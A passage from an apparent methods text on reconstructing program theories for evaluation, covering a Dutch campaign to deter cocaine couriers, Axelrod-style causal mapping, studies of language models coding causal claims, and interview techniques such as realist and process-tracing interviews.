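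A single warrant is unlikely to justify every step from leaflet to result. Potential couriers have to see the message, believe it, become frightened and turn the job down. The gangs must then fail to find replacements. Hoogerwerf describes what the American evaluator Michael Patton called a "conceptual gap", an essential intermediate factor missing from a theory. Patton's example was a plan for prison guards to counsel inmates, which depends on whether guards are suited to counseling.

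The courier argument seems to have such a gap, because it doesn't address whether traffickers can replace couriers who refuse. Jensema (2010), in *Fighting Drug Trafficking With a Substance–Oriented Approach*, reports that professional networks often booked dozens of couriers on one flight and accepted that some would be caught. By some estimates, at least 80 percent of the drugs got through. A campaign could persuade many individuals to refuse and still make little difference to how much cocaine arrived.

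### Charity and its price

The principle of charity tells an interpreter to prefer the reading that makes the most sense of what someone has said. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson used it in their work on translation and interpretation. Michael Scriven, a philosopher and leading figure in evaluation, recommended it for analyzing arguments in his 1976 textbook *Reasoning*. The principle guards against refuting positions that nobody holds, and if the best version of an argument fails, there is little point in examining the others.

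A charitable analyst might limit the courier warrant to people who fly by choice, don't yet know the dangers and have another way to earn money. Such people may well refuse once warned. But the analyst has now supplied an understanding of couriers that officials may have lacked. If the campaign fails, the failure won't count against the improved theory, because the people who kept flying were forced or desperate and the theory never applied to them. If officials had expected the leaflets to work on everyone, they would not find out that they had been wrong.

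Reading an argument charitably helps an evaluator decide whether there is a good case for a campaign, particularly while officials can still change the plan, but it is less useful for finding out which case the officials relied on. Evaluators who need to answer both questions can write two versions of the argument, one as close as possible to the documents and one with the extra conditions, and mark which conditions they added.

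### Fear of injury or fear of arrest

Since the proposal mentions medical dangers and arrest, at least two warrants fit it:

- If people learn that swallowing cocaine can kill them, they will refuse to swallow it.
- If people learn that officers will probably catch them, they will refuse to carry it.

Fear of injury should deter people from swallowing cocaine, but not necessarily from smuggling it. Jensema puts the lethal dose at one or two grams and the weight of a ball at about eight, so one burst ball could kill, and couriers swallowed about 90 on average. But a courier who fears this can tape the drug to his body or pack it in a suitcase. If this fear is the mechanism, the campaign could reduce the number of swallowers without reducing the amount of cocaine that arrives, and its effect should not depend on how many passengers customs officers search.

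Fear of arrest should discourage every smuggling method that officers can detect, but only where arrest is likely. In 2001, officers at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, arrested 1,303 couriers. Estimates of the total number of couriers ran as high as 500 a week, and Jensema puts the share caught at 5 percent. By that estimate, recruits had a 95 percent chance of getting through, and an honest leaflet that year would have had to include that figure. Near-total checks later made the threat believable, but officials were considering the campaign as a cheaper alternative to those checks. Cutting back the checks would have made the warning about arrest less true without affecting the truth of the warning about burst balls.

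This is a reason to read the proposal as resting mainly on fear of injury, at least if officials meant the campaign to replace the checks. Other documents point toward fear of arrest. *Drugssmokkel Schiphol* (2003), a letter to parliament from the Dutch minister of justice, explains that a 2002 plan had aimed to make the chance of being caught high enough to deter couriers and the organizations behind them. So fear of arrest was already an official warrant for enforcement. Officials may have carried it over to the campaign, but the letter doesn't show that they did.

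To find out which warrant the officials had in mind, an analyst could look at drafts of the leaflets or check whether the officials planned to consult doctors or customs officers. The officials' willingness to reduce the checks would also be evidence, though the analyst would then be inferring beliefs from choices rather than from arguments.

The minister's letter contains some evidence on whether couriers respond more to fear of detection or fear of injury. The share of swallowers among couriers fell from 52.3 percent in January 2003 to 27.7 percent in August. The minister thought a new body scanner at the airport on Curaçao might be the cause, and reported that smugglers had switched to luggage and to carrying drugs on the body. Swallowing was presumably no more dangerous in August than in January, so the switch fits fear of detection better. However, the scanner may also have stopped swallowers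 before they boarded, which would lower their share in Amsterdam even if no smugglers had changed their method.

Missed flights provide further evidence. Checks before departure began in April 2002. By the end of June 2003, just over 8,000 more passengers than usual had failed to turn up for flights on Curaçao, and almost 5,000 more in the Netherlands. Many were probably couriers avoiding a search. Some may only have changed their route, since police analysts had noticed smuggling shift to the neighboring island of Bonaire. The analysts also concluded that extra cells, detectives and equipment in the Netherlands had generally not measurably reduced the number of couriers.

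Later events suggest that "fear of arrest" is itself too broad. When the courts and prisons could not cope, prosecutors stopped pursuing most first-time couriers with less than three kilos. Officers still confiscated the drugs, and airlines could bar the couriers for up to three years. From December 2003, officers also checked every passenger arriving from Curaçao. According to Jensema, the number of couriers had fallen enough by January 2006 for prosecutors to take them all to court again. Much of the fall therefore came while many of those caught did not face prison. Jensema describes the policy as an attempt to make smuggling unprofitable rather than to frighten people. A leaflet based on that idea would warn recruits that they would lose the cocaine and would not mention prison.

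Punishment may still have affected how people smuggled. A later ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reported that swallowers made up a larger share of those caught once people with small amounts no longer faced prosecution. Swallowers carry small amounts. In 2002, couriers who hid the drug inside their bodies, including swallowers, were 39 percent of those arrested but had only 11 percent of the cocaine. Some smugglers may have switched to smaller loads to avoid prosecution, or stricter checks may have deterred people with full suitcases, leaving swallowers as a larger share of a smaller group.

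All this evidence is about actual searches and penalties, and people may respond differently to a leaflet. A direct test would be to warn some neighborhoods that swallowed balls of cocaine can burst, warn others about arrest, and then count the couriers from each group by smuggling method. If the warning about bursting led to fewer swallowers but more suitcases, fear of injury would be changing how couriers smuggle, but the campaign would still have failed to keep the cocaine out.

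### Testing the warrant against health campaigns

In 2007, Kruisbergen concluded without such a trial that the conditions for frightening couriers successfully were missing. The guide reports a "huge discrepancy" between the couriers' circumstances and those in which health campaigns had worked.

Research on fear suggests what such conditions may be. Elliott's *The psychology of fear appeals revisited* reviewed the literature up to 2003 and concluded that personal relevance and efficacy matter more than the severity of the outcome. Efficacy here means roughly that people believe they can do something to remove the danger. Without that belief, they may deal with their fear by ignoring the message. According to *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), messages that stress severity often have no effect or make behavior worse, yet they are popular, possibly because their designers find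 it hard to foresee defensive reactions.

Many couriers would be poor targets for a warning. A courier who refuses gives up the gang's payment, whereas a smoker who quits saves money as well as reducing the danger. Court reports cited by Jensema describe some couriers as flying under threat and others as poorly educated, jobless people who smuggled to survive. But some saw smuggling as an easy way to earn a holiday and some pocket money, and a warning might have worked on them.

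The wider literature is more favorable to fear appeals than these reviews suggest. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that appeals to fear had, on average, a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior, and worked better when they also told people what they could do. So the general warrant has some support. Kruisbergen objected that its conditions were missing in this case, and the later finding does little to weaken that objection.

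His method also shows why the choice of premise matters. Evaluations of anti-smoking campaigns are relevant only if the warrant covers smokers as well as couriers. An official could have replied that the proposal assumed nothing about smokers, and he would have been right if the premise were only the logical minimum. But he would then have needed another reason to expect the leaflets to work on couriers. Health campaigns are also better evidence about fear of injury than about fear of arrest, so an evaluator would want to check research on criminal deterrence too.

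In a later study, *Voorkomen is beter dan genezen…, toch?* ("Prevention is better than cure..., right?"), Kruisbergen and de Jonge (2023) examined Dutch information campaigns against organized crime. They found several of the underlying assumptions fundamentally flawed and warned that some campaigns might cause the harm they were meant to prevent. Trimbos-instituut also concludes that informing and deterring young people mostly fail, but it relies on their work, so its conclusion is not independent. It adds that nobody has ever tested most of the games, escape rooms and campaigns now in use.

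### Commitments and beliefs

Argumentation analysis can show what a person must assume for an argument to hold. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst chose to study such commitments rather than states of mind. One of their rules for reasonable discussion forbids people from disowning a premise they left implicit or attributing to an opponent a premise the opponent never implied. If a minister told parliament that the leaflets would reduce smuggling and they failed, he could not fairly deny having assumed that the message would change what couriers did. Parliament could hold him to that assumption without knowing what he privately thought.

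The method can't establish what a designer believed. In interviews, some people who develop health campaigns said they used threatening material to attract attention or because they had no alternative, and many had to deal with supervisors or funders who preferred it. A designer in that position may produce a leaflet that makes sense only if fear works, while doubting that it does.

It is not clear that anyone was committed to the courier argument. In the guide's account, officials were asking whether a campaign could work, not claiming that it could. The reconstructed warrants show what they would have had to assume to answer yes.

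## Coding texts into causal maps, by hand and by language model

Argumentation analysis deals with one argument at a time, but the minutes of a long meeting may contain hundreds of causal claims from a dozen speakers. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod and his co-authors proposed a way to see how such claims fit together in *Structure of Decision* (1976). The analyst turns what a person says into a causal map, which Axelrod called a "cognitive map". This is a diagram of concepts joined by arrows, and each arrow shows whether the speaker thinks one concept will raise or lower another.

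As Hoogerwerf describes the procedure, a coder goes through the text sentence by sentence and lists the concepts and causal claims separately. The coder treats each concept as a variable, so "good government" becomes "quality of government". The coder marks a claim with a plus sign if more of the cause brings more of the effect, a minus sign if it brings less, and a zero if the speaker thinks it makes no difference. The coder then draws the concepts as points and the claims as arrows between them. Policy options go on the left because no arrows lead to them, and the overall benefit to the speaker or the organization, which Axelrod called utility, goes on the right because no arrows lead away from it.

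### Cecil on Persia

Axelrod studied the British Eastern Committee, which discussed policy toward Persia (now Iran) in 1918. In one passage, the politician Lord Robert Cecil explains why he had been drawn to a policy of leaving Persia to deal with its own problems. The coder found four concepts and six claims in the passage.

| Cause | Cecil's words | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent in Persia | "not really justifiable" | British utility | − |
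| Quality of Persian government | "not at all certain" that it mattered | British utility | 0 |
| British interference | had not "conduced to the improvement" | Quality of Persian government | 0 or − |
| British interference | government had become "decidedly worse" | Quality of Persian government | − |
| British interference | none (the coder wrote "requires") | Money spent in Persia | + |
| Leaving Persia alone | "a good deal to be said for" it | British utility | + |

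To find out what the map implies, the analyst multiplies the signs along each path. A path with one minus sign is negative, a path with two is positive, and a path with any zero is zero. Interference raises spending (+) and spending lowers British utility (−), so the first path is negative. Interference makes Persian government worse (−), but the quality of Persian government doesn't affect British utility (0), so the second path is zero. On balance, interference harms Britain, and anyone with these beliefs should oppose it. Cecil drew the same conclusion at the end of the passage, in the sixth claim.

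The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on a link that the coder supplied. Cecil never says that interference costs money. The coder was no doubt right to infer it, since Cecil complains about the spending and the interference in one sentence. But without that link, the only path from interference to British utility has a weight of zero, and the map would imply indifference.

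The map also doesn't mark tense, so when Cecil says the idea attracted him "at one time", the coded fragment can't show whether it still did.

When two paths have opposite signs, the rule doesn't determine the net effect. Suppose an analyst maps the Dutch proposal to warn cocaine couriers. The warning raises fear of swallowing the drug (+), fear reduces swallowing (−), and swallowing increases the amount of cocaine that arrives (+), so the path is negative, as officials would have hoped. But the same fear may lead couriers to use suitcases instead (+), which also increases the amount that arrives (+), so this path is positive. To tell which effect is larger, the analyst would have to know how strong each link is, and speakers seldom give that information.

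### What coding costs and what it loses

Axelrod estimated that coding takes two to four hours per 1,000 words, plus about two more for related tasks such as checking whether coders agree and drawing the map. At that rate, 20,000 words of meeting minutes would take 80 to 120 hours. The resulting map gives the analyst a quick overview and makes gaps, contradictions and clusters of ideas easy to see.

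Axelrod accepted that coding loses the subtlety of what people say, because he wanted to study the structure of their claims. Hoogerwerf lists other limits, crediting W. Dijkhuis. Causal maps suit effects that always run in the same direction and add up. They are bad at showing necessary conditions. Many anti-corruption reforms, for example, need a minimum of civil liberty. An arrow with a plus sign from civil liberty to honest government would mean that liberty helps by itself, but the belief is that the reforms do little without it. Interactions in general are also hard to show. Frightening messages work better when they also tell people what they can do, and two separate arrows can't express this.

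Part-whole relations don't fit either. The quality of lessons is part of the quality of a school, so an arrow from one to the other would present a matter of definition as a causal belief. An analyst can write such things in a note beside the map, but the note won't affect the result of applying the sign rule.

Coders sometimes draw causal arrows from value judgments. Cecil called the spending "not really justifiable", and the coder recorded this as a claim that the spending lowered British utility. That is probably what he meant, but a speaker could use the same words to object on principle. Ehren and colleagues faced the same problem when they turned politicians' remarks about the responsibility of schools into predictions.

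### Maps made from many people's claims

Axelrod mostly mapped one person's beliefs at a time. *Causal mapping for evaluators* (Powell, Copestake and Remnant, 2023) traces how others extended the method to groups. In 1977, for instance, researchers mapped the beliefs of several members of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra and merged the results into an average map. Evaluators now often use causal mapping to analyze interviews with a program's participants. In the Qualitative Impact Protocol, which Copestake and Remnant helped develop, interviewers ask people what has changed in their lives, what caused the changes, and what caused those causes.

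Powell and his co-authors code more simply than Axelrod did. An arrow means only that someone claims one thing influenced another. They don't record how strong the influence was or mark it plus or minus, so an analyst can't multiply signs. But each arrow stays linked to the quotation it came from and the person who said it, which a written theory of change normally leaves out. They treat the finished map as a store of evidence that an analyst can search to find how many people mentioned a link or whether any path leads from the program to some outcome. They warn that the number of people who mention a link shows only how much evidence there is for it, not how strong the influence is.

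A map of thousands of claims is unreadable, so analysts draw smaller maps that each answer one question. In doing so, they can leave out the negative stories, by accident or on purpose. A map that shows only the most common links may also omit a harmful side effect that just two people noticed.

Such a map pools claims, so it can contain a complete chain from activity to outcome that no single person described. Causal Map (2025), the software company that Powell directs, welcomes this. Following the evaluator John Mayne, it argues that a program theory "need not be something that any person necessarily possessed or articulated", and that evaluators can build one as they collect evidence. The 2023 article more cautiously calls such a chain a "possible argument" and leaves open whether anyone ever made it.

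An example in that article shows why it matters whether anyone did. A pig farmer says that compensation for diseased pigs left him with more cash. A wheat farmer says that more cash let him buy more seed. If the analyst joins these claims, the map shows a path from pig compensation to seed. Neither farmer said this, and it makes sense only for people who both keep pigs and grow wheat. Powell and his co-authors call this the transitivity trap.

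They also offer a measure that helps to separate reconstructions from new theories, the "source thread count", which is the number of people who each mention a complete path between two points. Suppose three members of staff each say that training gives women confidence and that confident women borrow more. The count is three, and the analyst has recovered a belief that three people hold. If instead one of them says only that training gives women confidence, and the other two say only that confident women borrow more, the count is zero. The analyst has then joined different people's links into a hypothesis of their own.

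This may be too strict for organizations, where knowledge is divided among people. A trainer may understand how a course builds confidence, while a loan officer understands why confident women borrow. If they work to one plan and rely on each other, the program rests on the whole chain, although neither could describe all of it. Powell and his co-authors also suggest that people don't carry complete causal maps in their heads, but put smaller pieces together when they need to, for example when a researcher asks. If so, even one person's map is partly a product of the interview. To call a pooled map a reconstruction, an analyst would need evidence that people in the program had already connected the pieces, such as a plan that both the trainer and the loan officer had worked on.

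It also matters whose claims go into the map. *Does our theory match your theory?* (Powell, Copestake and colleagues, 2023) examines an entrepreneurship program for rural women smallholders in Ghana, run by two savings and credit organizations, and compares participants' stories with the program's original theory of change. Such stories can show that an official theory is wrong or incomplete, although, as Causal Map points out, a link that nobody mentioned may still be real. But they are not evidence of what the program's designers believed, so a map made only from participants' accounts is a new theory, though it may be better than the official one.

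Powell has since automated most of this work with other colleagues. *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale* (Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan, 2025) describes a system in which an AI interviews people, software codes their answers, and the evaluator doesn't need a theory beforehand. Evaluators can also use this kind of coding on minutes, memoranda or staff interviews to recover an existing theory, but in both cases the quality of the map depends on the quality of the coding.

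### How well language models find causal claims

Some automated systems follow steps similar to Axelrod's. In *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), a language model lists the nouns in a text and keeps those that can serve as variables. It then takes each pair of variables and looks for evidence that one has a positive, negative or zero influence on the other. It can quote the text to justify each arrow.

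Steve Powell and Gabriele Caldas Cabral tested a language model on typical evaluation material in *AI-assisted causal mapping* (2025). According to a summary by Causal Map (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 about 15 pages of interviews from a 2019 evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition program, which expert analysts had already coded by hand. People then checked that each link joined the right factors, reflected a causal claim the speaker had made, concerned something real and not hypothetical, and pointed the right way. With no list of labels, the model produced 180 links, of which 84 percent passed all four checks. With a partial list taken from the human coding, it produced 172, of which 87 percent passed.

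These figures measure precision, the share of the model's links that are right. They give little information about recall, the share of the claims in the text that the model found. Powell and Caldas Cabral only compared the number of links the model produced with the number in the human coding, and a model that missed some claims and split others in two could reach the same total. The detailed maps differed from the human ones but looked broadly similar when both were reduced to the most common general factors. The sample was small and fairly easy, the checking was informal, and Causal Map sells software for this kind of work.

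Some evidence on recall comes from ordinary theme coding, in which researchers pick out passages on a topic whether or not they contain a causal claim. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers chose 428 excerpts from interviews with 20 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 56 percent of them, and a version with an added knowledge base found 29 percent. Not every miss was an error, since two people would also choose somewhat different passages.

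Powell and Caldas Cabral told the model to ignore hypothetical statements and wishes. This suits interviews about what has already happened, but it would be a mistake with a planning document. "If we train these women, they will start businesses" is hypothetical, and it is also the program theory. An evaluator who reused the instruction on a funding proposal could lose most of the theory he was trying to reconstruct.

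Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, set a harder test, closer to reconstruction. They collected 292 academic papers whose authors had drawn a causal diagram of their subject, removed the diagram and direct references to it, and asked ten models to rebuild it from the remaining text. The original diagram served as an answer key, which evaluators rarely have. The diagrams averaged 25 concepts and 37 links, and the researchers told the models how many concepts to find.

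The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Only 33 percent of its links matched the authors' diagram, compared with 17 percent for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The models almost never reversed an arrow. Explicitness had a much larger effect on scores, which were about half as high for papers that mentioned the fewest of the diagram's concepts as for those that mentioned the most.

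No reader could have found some of the missing links, because on average about 12 percent of a diagram's concepts did not appear in the text. The human baseline is also limited to one economist, who rebuilt the diagram for one paper, on farming in China's Qinba Mountains, and identified the three main causes in the part that Saklad and colleagues show. Another language model did the grading. Stronger models have appeared since, so repeating the test would probably produce higher scores.

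The errors are more useful to an evaluator than the scores. Although two thirds of Opus 4.5's links were missing from the authors' diagrams, 88 percent had some support in the text. So most of the extra links were claims a reader could find in the paper but the authors hadn't included in their own theory. A policy memorandum also contains many causal remarks about history, other policies and the views of opponents, so an analyst still has to work out which remarks describe something the program depends on.

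However, all the experiments together cost less than 1,000 dollars. If the papers average about 6,000 words, coding them by hand at Axelrod's rates would take at least 7,000 hours. An evaluator could use a small part of the time saved to check every link a model produces.

### Links that the text does not contain

The most important check is whether each link came from the text. Language models learn from large amounts of writing about schools, crime and farming, and can produce sensible causal claims about these subjects without being given a document. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that does this on purpose, prompting a model for topics, causal questions and plausible causal statements and then joining the answers into large maps. A model coding a memorandum can fill gaps in the same way, and the links it invents look the same on the map as those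 taken from the text.

In Saklad and colleagues' results, about 10 percent of the links from Google's Gemini 3 Pro had no support in the text, compared with 12 percent for Opus 4.5 and a third for Llama 3.1 8B. The true shares may be higher, because the links counted as supported include some that the grader found only in the authors' diagram. In the paper on the Qinba Mountains, the authors named sunshine, rainfall and arable land as the natural basis of farming, but DeepSeek R1 left sunshine and rainfall out of its map. It also added a link from flexible loans to cash crops, which sounds reasonable but was not part of the authors' theory.

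The way an analyst asks the question can make this worse. *InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3 8B, a small model, to map the causes of patients' problems from transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions. Two clinicians also mapped each session. The model listed the problems and their possible causes, then answered true or false when asked whether one item in a pair caused the other. Its maps were about the same size as the clinicians', but the clinicians tended to draw chains while the model produced webs, with an average of 1.06 triangles per map against the clinicians' 0.40 and 0.14.

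A model that considers each pair of factors separately may turn a chain from A to B to C into a triangle by adding an arrow straight from A to C, since A does affect C through B. In a program theory, the extra arrow would be misleading. Suppose a map shows that a breakfast club improves schoolwork by relieving hunger, but also has an arrow straight from the club to schoolwork. If the club turns out not to relieve hunger, the theory will still seem to hold, because the map contains a second route that nobody proposed.

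Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's maps fall within the normal range of human variation, but their data support this for only half of the sessions. On a measure of how similar two maps are in structure, the clinicians in one group scored 0.37 with each other, and the model scored 0.40 and 0.46 with them. In the other group, the clinicians scored 0.53 with each other, and the model scored only 0.36 and 0.40 with them.

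Checking every pair also creates many chances for error. A map with 25 concepts has 600 possible arrows, and the average diagram in Saklad and colleagues' collection had 37. If a model wrongly accepted 5 percent of the other 563, it would add about 28 false links to the 37 real ones.

Models may also give an answer when they should decline. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), a model and a human coder each counted the paths and variables in 20 causal diagrams. They agreed on 17 to 19 of the 20, depending on the measure, and a review of the disagreements mostly favored the model. But the human judged one diagram unreadable, while the model still reported counts for it.

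Invented links do the most damage when a program's theory is odd or mistaken, which is also when a reconstruction is most useful. A model that coded the papers behind the Dutch municipal pay revision might add that people also change jobs to live near their families or to get more interesting work. The map would be more accurate about why officials leave, but it would hide the government's mistaken belief about poaching.

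Human analysts also supply links, as Axelrod's coder did for Cecil, and they have to when they choose between possible warrants. They can list those links separately and mark them as their own. Evaluators can ask a model to do the same, and to give an exact quotation for each remaining link. A text search will show whether the quotation is real, but someone still has to read it, because a real quotation may not support the link. The sentence about compliance control in the Dutch senate minutes, for example, states an aim, not a prediction.

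Evaluators should also record which model did the coding. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), two recent OpenAI models with identical instructions gave the same main label to between 74 and 98 percent of 125 papers, depending on the field. If an evaluator codes a program's early documents with one model and its later documents with another, some of the apparent changes in the theory may come from switching models.

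An evaluator could also change the text to test whether a model is coding it or relying on general knowledge. For example, they could rewrite Cecil's speech to say that Persian government had become decidedly better under British interference. The arrow from interference to the quality of government should then change from minus to plus. If it stays minus, the model didn't get the sign from the speech.

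## Interviewing the people who run a program

Coding a text can recover only the beliefs that somebody has put into words. In an interview, an evaluator can ask about unstated beliefs, but asking "What is your program's theory?" seldom reveals them. The central belief may be tacit or seem too obvious to mention, and many managers repeat phrases they have already used in funding applications and annual reports.

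The evaluator Rosemary Cairns interviewed a group of men in a hotel in Juba, South Sudan, who had traveled around a remote area urging people to stay peaceful before the referendum on independence. The main figures she had received beforehand were the numbers of meetings and attendees. In *How can you get stakeholders to articulate how they think*, a page on the evaluation website BetterEvaluation, she recalls that the men seemed either bored or eager to tell her what she wanted to hear. So she asked them to draw a map of where they had worked, and as they stood at the flip chart they began to tell stories. In one, young men with guns had been stealing soda on its way to a village shop, and the peace workers had told them they could sell cattle and buy the soda instead.

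The soda story contains the causal belief that armed young men will stop stealing if someone points out an honest way to get what they want. Asking about theory would probably not have produced it. The map may not be the only reason the story came out, though, because Cairns also told the men about a peacemaker in Sudan whose work had lowered the price of millet, and this got them talking about their own successes.

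### The elicitation method

Indirect questions are central to the elicitation method, one of Leeuw's three approaches. As the European Commission's guide describes it, the interviewer prepares "trigger questions" and keeps the atmosphere open-ended and playful to make it easier for people to depart from the official wording. The interviewer also asks people to adopt unusual roles, sets them "up against themselves" and listens for inconsistencies. Afterward, the evaluator gives feedback to each person and to the team. The method also includes studying documents and watching people at work.

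BetterEvaluation's *Articulating mental models* reproduces a list of questions by Sue Funnell and Patricia Rogers. They suggest asking the interviewee for an example of the program working really well, then asking why they chose it and what makes it work. They also suggest asking what keeps participants from a better life, how the program would overcome those barriers, and who else would have to act differently. Whenever an answer connects two things, the evaluator can ask why one should lead to the other, which is the question most likely to bring out a mechanism.

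An evaluator of a school breakfast club might ask the head teacher:

- "Tell me about a child the club has helped. What do you think made the difference?"
- "How would you explain the club to a neighbor who had never heard of it?"
- "Imagine you're a parent who thinks the club is a waste of money. What would you say to me?"
- "If you had to give up either the food or the early start, which would you keep?"
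- "You told me hunger was the main problem, but most of the children you invited are the ones who come late. How did you choose them?"

Playing the skeptical parent lets the head teacher voice doubts without presenting them as their own. Asking the head teacher to choose between the food and the early start separates two mechanisms, relieving hunger and getting children to school on time, that a general question would leave mixed together. The question about latecomers points to an inconsistency in the head teacher's account. The answer may reveal that punctuality mattered all along, but the head teacher may also invent a reason to reconcile the two statements. The evaluator should therefore record what the head teacher said before and after the challenge.

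Individual feedback lets people correct the evaluator's account of their views. Feedback to the team may show that the cook and the head teacher believe in different mechanisms, if the evaluator hasn't already merged their answers.

### Putting a draft theory to the respondent

An interviewer using the elicitation method tries not to suggest an answer. In a realist interview, which Ray Pawson proposed in 1996, the interviewer instead explains a draft theory of the program and asks the respondent to correct it.

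In *The Craft of Interviewing in Realist Evaluation*, Manzano (2016) says she thinks realist evaluators should steer the conversation toward the theory they want to test. Textbooks, by contrast, often tell interviewers to hide what they know and play the "amiable incompetent". She describes three phases. In "theory gleaning", the evaluator asks exploratory questions, preferably of people who know the program well, such as ward managers. In "theory refinement", the evaluator presents draft explanations and the evidence for them, for example by describing a problem from another city and asking whether it has come up locally. In "theory consolidation", the evaluator fine-tunes the few theories that remain.

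Her main example is a study of a British policy that fined social services when they delayed a patient's discharge from hospital. The evaluator told a discharge nurse that, on one theory, the policy was sending people into care homes too soon, then asked about a particular patient and ended with "Right?" The nurse thought the man could have managed at home with three or four care visits a day and another at night, but he had been in hospital for a long time and was scared of being on his own. Manzano expanded the theory to include the idea that some patients see a care home as the safer option.

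A general question about the effects of fines would probably not have produced such an exact correction. But the nurse was correcting a theory of how the policy worked in practice, not the one ministers held when they introduced the fines.

Respondents may simply accept the theories an interviewer offers. *Using the realist interview approach to maintain theoretical awareness in realist studies* (Mukumbang, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews about clubs for people taking HIV medication in South Africa's Western Cape. Stable patients meet in groups, collect their tablets quickly and avoid the clinic's queues. The researchers had two draft theories of why members keep taking the tablets. One was that the group's support motivates them, and the other was that they fear losing the club's benefits if they break its rules. When the interviewer explained both to a club nurse and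 asked how the club worked, the nurse called it "a combination of your theories". The researchers later presented both theories to the program's designers and managers, who discussed them in two groups. Each group accepted both theories, and the meeting eventually agreed to combine them because different patients respond to different things.

They may all have been right, but people being polite or with no firm view would have given the same answer. The details in the nurse's reply are more useful than the verdict. Much of it was about waiting. Club members leave the clinic by half past eight and can still go to work, while those who miss a session and don't collect their tablets within five days go back to the ordinary queue. A program manager who had earlier answered an open question about the clubs' purpose also talked about queues and staff workload. In the published extract, the manager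 never mentioned group support. The draft theories drew on a review of psychological theories as well as on interviews, so the nurse may partly have been agreeing with ideas the researchers had brought with them.

The wording of a question can also lead the respondent. One question in Manzano's guide first suggests that the new program may raise stress levels, then asks how this has affected relations with colleagues. A respondent who had noticed no extra stress would have to reject the premise before answering.

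Evaluators can keep much of the realist interview's precision and reduce the risk of leading respondents by asking open questions first and noting the answers before presenting any draft theory. They can then present rival theories, tie them to a particular case, as Manzano did, and ask for an example that fits none of them. A correction is better evidence than agreement, which takes no thought. Evaluators should also publish their questions so that readers can judge how far the interviewers led their respondents. Manzano reviewed 40 realist evaluations in health from 2004 to 2013, of which 32 used interviews, and found that most reported little about what the interviewers had asked.

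### Asking what people did

In *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025) object that realist interviews encourage respondents to speculate about mechanisms that may not exist. In process tracing, evaluators break a program into a sequence of actions and responses and look for evidence of each one. Interviewers therefore ask people what they did, what they meant to achieve and how they understood what others did. They might ask a manager "Do you recall why you did that?" and a participant "Did you understand the information?" The evaluator, not the respondent, then judges whether the answers support a causal link.

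Their example is a program for migrants returning to their home countries. Officers from local job agencies spent a few months at an advisory center to learn about returnees' needs, through training and by sitting in on counseling sessions, and then apply what they had learned at their own agencies. The manager who had set up the program described a clear structure and a work plan, but two officers said it had little structure. Some months later, a new manager, who had less reason to defend the program, admitted that the curriculum was still in progress. The evaluators also asked the donor for the work plan, which helped them reconcile the accounts.

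Camacho Garland and colleagues advise choosing respondents who know about the step in question, remember it clearly and have little to gain from misrepresenting it. If a step involves two parties, they recommend interviewing both. After each interview, they fill in a grid that records which steps the answers support, how much the respondent knew and how likely the respondent was to distort the truth.

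This procedure mainly establishes whether a step took place, not what the program's makers believed. But their answers about intentions are evidence of what they believed. If the manager arranged the counseling sessions so that officers would copy more experienced advisers, that intention is part of the program theory, whether or not any officer did so. An evaluator reconstructing the theory could add a column to the grid for what each respondent expected to happen.

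### A childcare program in Saskatchewan

Two published cases show in detail how evaluators built a program theory from interviews. *First steps* (Fick and Muhajarine, 2019) examines Healthy Start-Départ Santé, a Canadian program to get young children in childcare centers to eat better and move more. Staff at each center received a training session, a follow-up session, a kit of materials and ten months of regular contact with program staff. The program worked in some centers but not in others that faced similar challenges, and nobody knew why.

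Fick and Muhajarine read the program's internal documents and then interviewed two groups. The first was eight people who had developed the program, including nutritionists and epidemiologists. Five met as a focus group and three gave individual interviews. The researchers explained what they meant by contexts, mechanisms and outcomes, and asked the developers to brainstorm examples of each, which produced three lists. The second group was four trainers, interviewed by telephone. The researchers asked them about their experiences, such as whether the training had seemed to work better with a particular type of center, and why, but didn't ask them for mechanisms.

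Fick and Muhajarine thought the trainers' stories gave more depth than lists would have, which fits the advice of Camacho Garland and colleagues. Their comparison isn't a fair test of the two kinds of question, though, because trainers also see more of the centers than developers do.

The researchers assembled 28 combinations of context, mechanism and outcome from the documents and interviews. These were mostly about getting the program started, and much less about whether it went on working, so the researchers drew 15 more from published studies of similar programs. The finished theory has four stages: training persuades staff to adopt the program, staff put it into practice, they keep it up and set an example, and the children eat better and move more.

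Much of the account of lasting effects on children therefore came from the literature. This was a sensible way to fill the gap, because Fick and Muhajarine wanted a theory to test. But a reader who wants to know what the developers believed would need to separate out the parts that came from them. The mechanisms are also rather general. At all four stages, people succeed partly because they feel supported, and someone would probably say that about almost any childcare program.

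For the next round, with the centers' directors and educators, the researchers drafted some questions that invite agreement, such as whether the program fits the respondent's values. They also drafted a better-balanced question, which mentions that some people hold centers responsible for children's healthy development while others hold parents responsible, then asks what the respondent thinks, so that either answer is easy to give.

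### Six conditions at UCLA

In the second case, the people involved thought they already had a theory. California banned affirmative action in 1996. Between fall 1997 and fall 1998, the number of African American freshmen at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) fell by 42.6 percent and the number of Latino freshmen by 33.1 percent. The university set up a large outreach program to help more pupils from local public schools qualify for admission. In *The User-Oriented Evaluator's Role in Formulating a Program Theory*, Christie and Alkin (2003) describe how they came to evaluate the program.

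Outreach staff told Christie and Alkin that a program theory guided the work. This theory was a list of six conditions that UCLA faculty had drawn from research on schools, including a "college-going culture", a rigorous curriculum and high-quality teaching. Christie and Alkin realized that the list described a successful school but didn't explain how Saturday classes or financial aid workshops would help to create one. An interviewer who had asked only "Do you have a program theory?" would have heard "yes" and might not have asked anything more.

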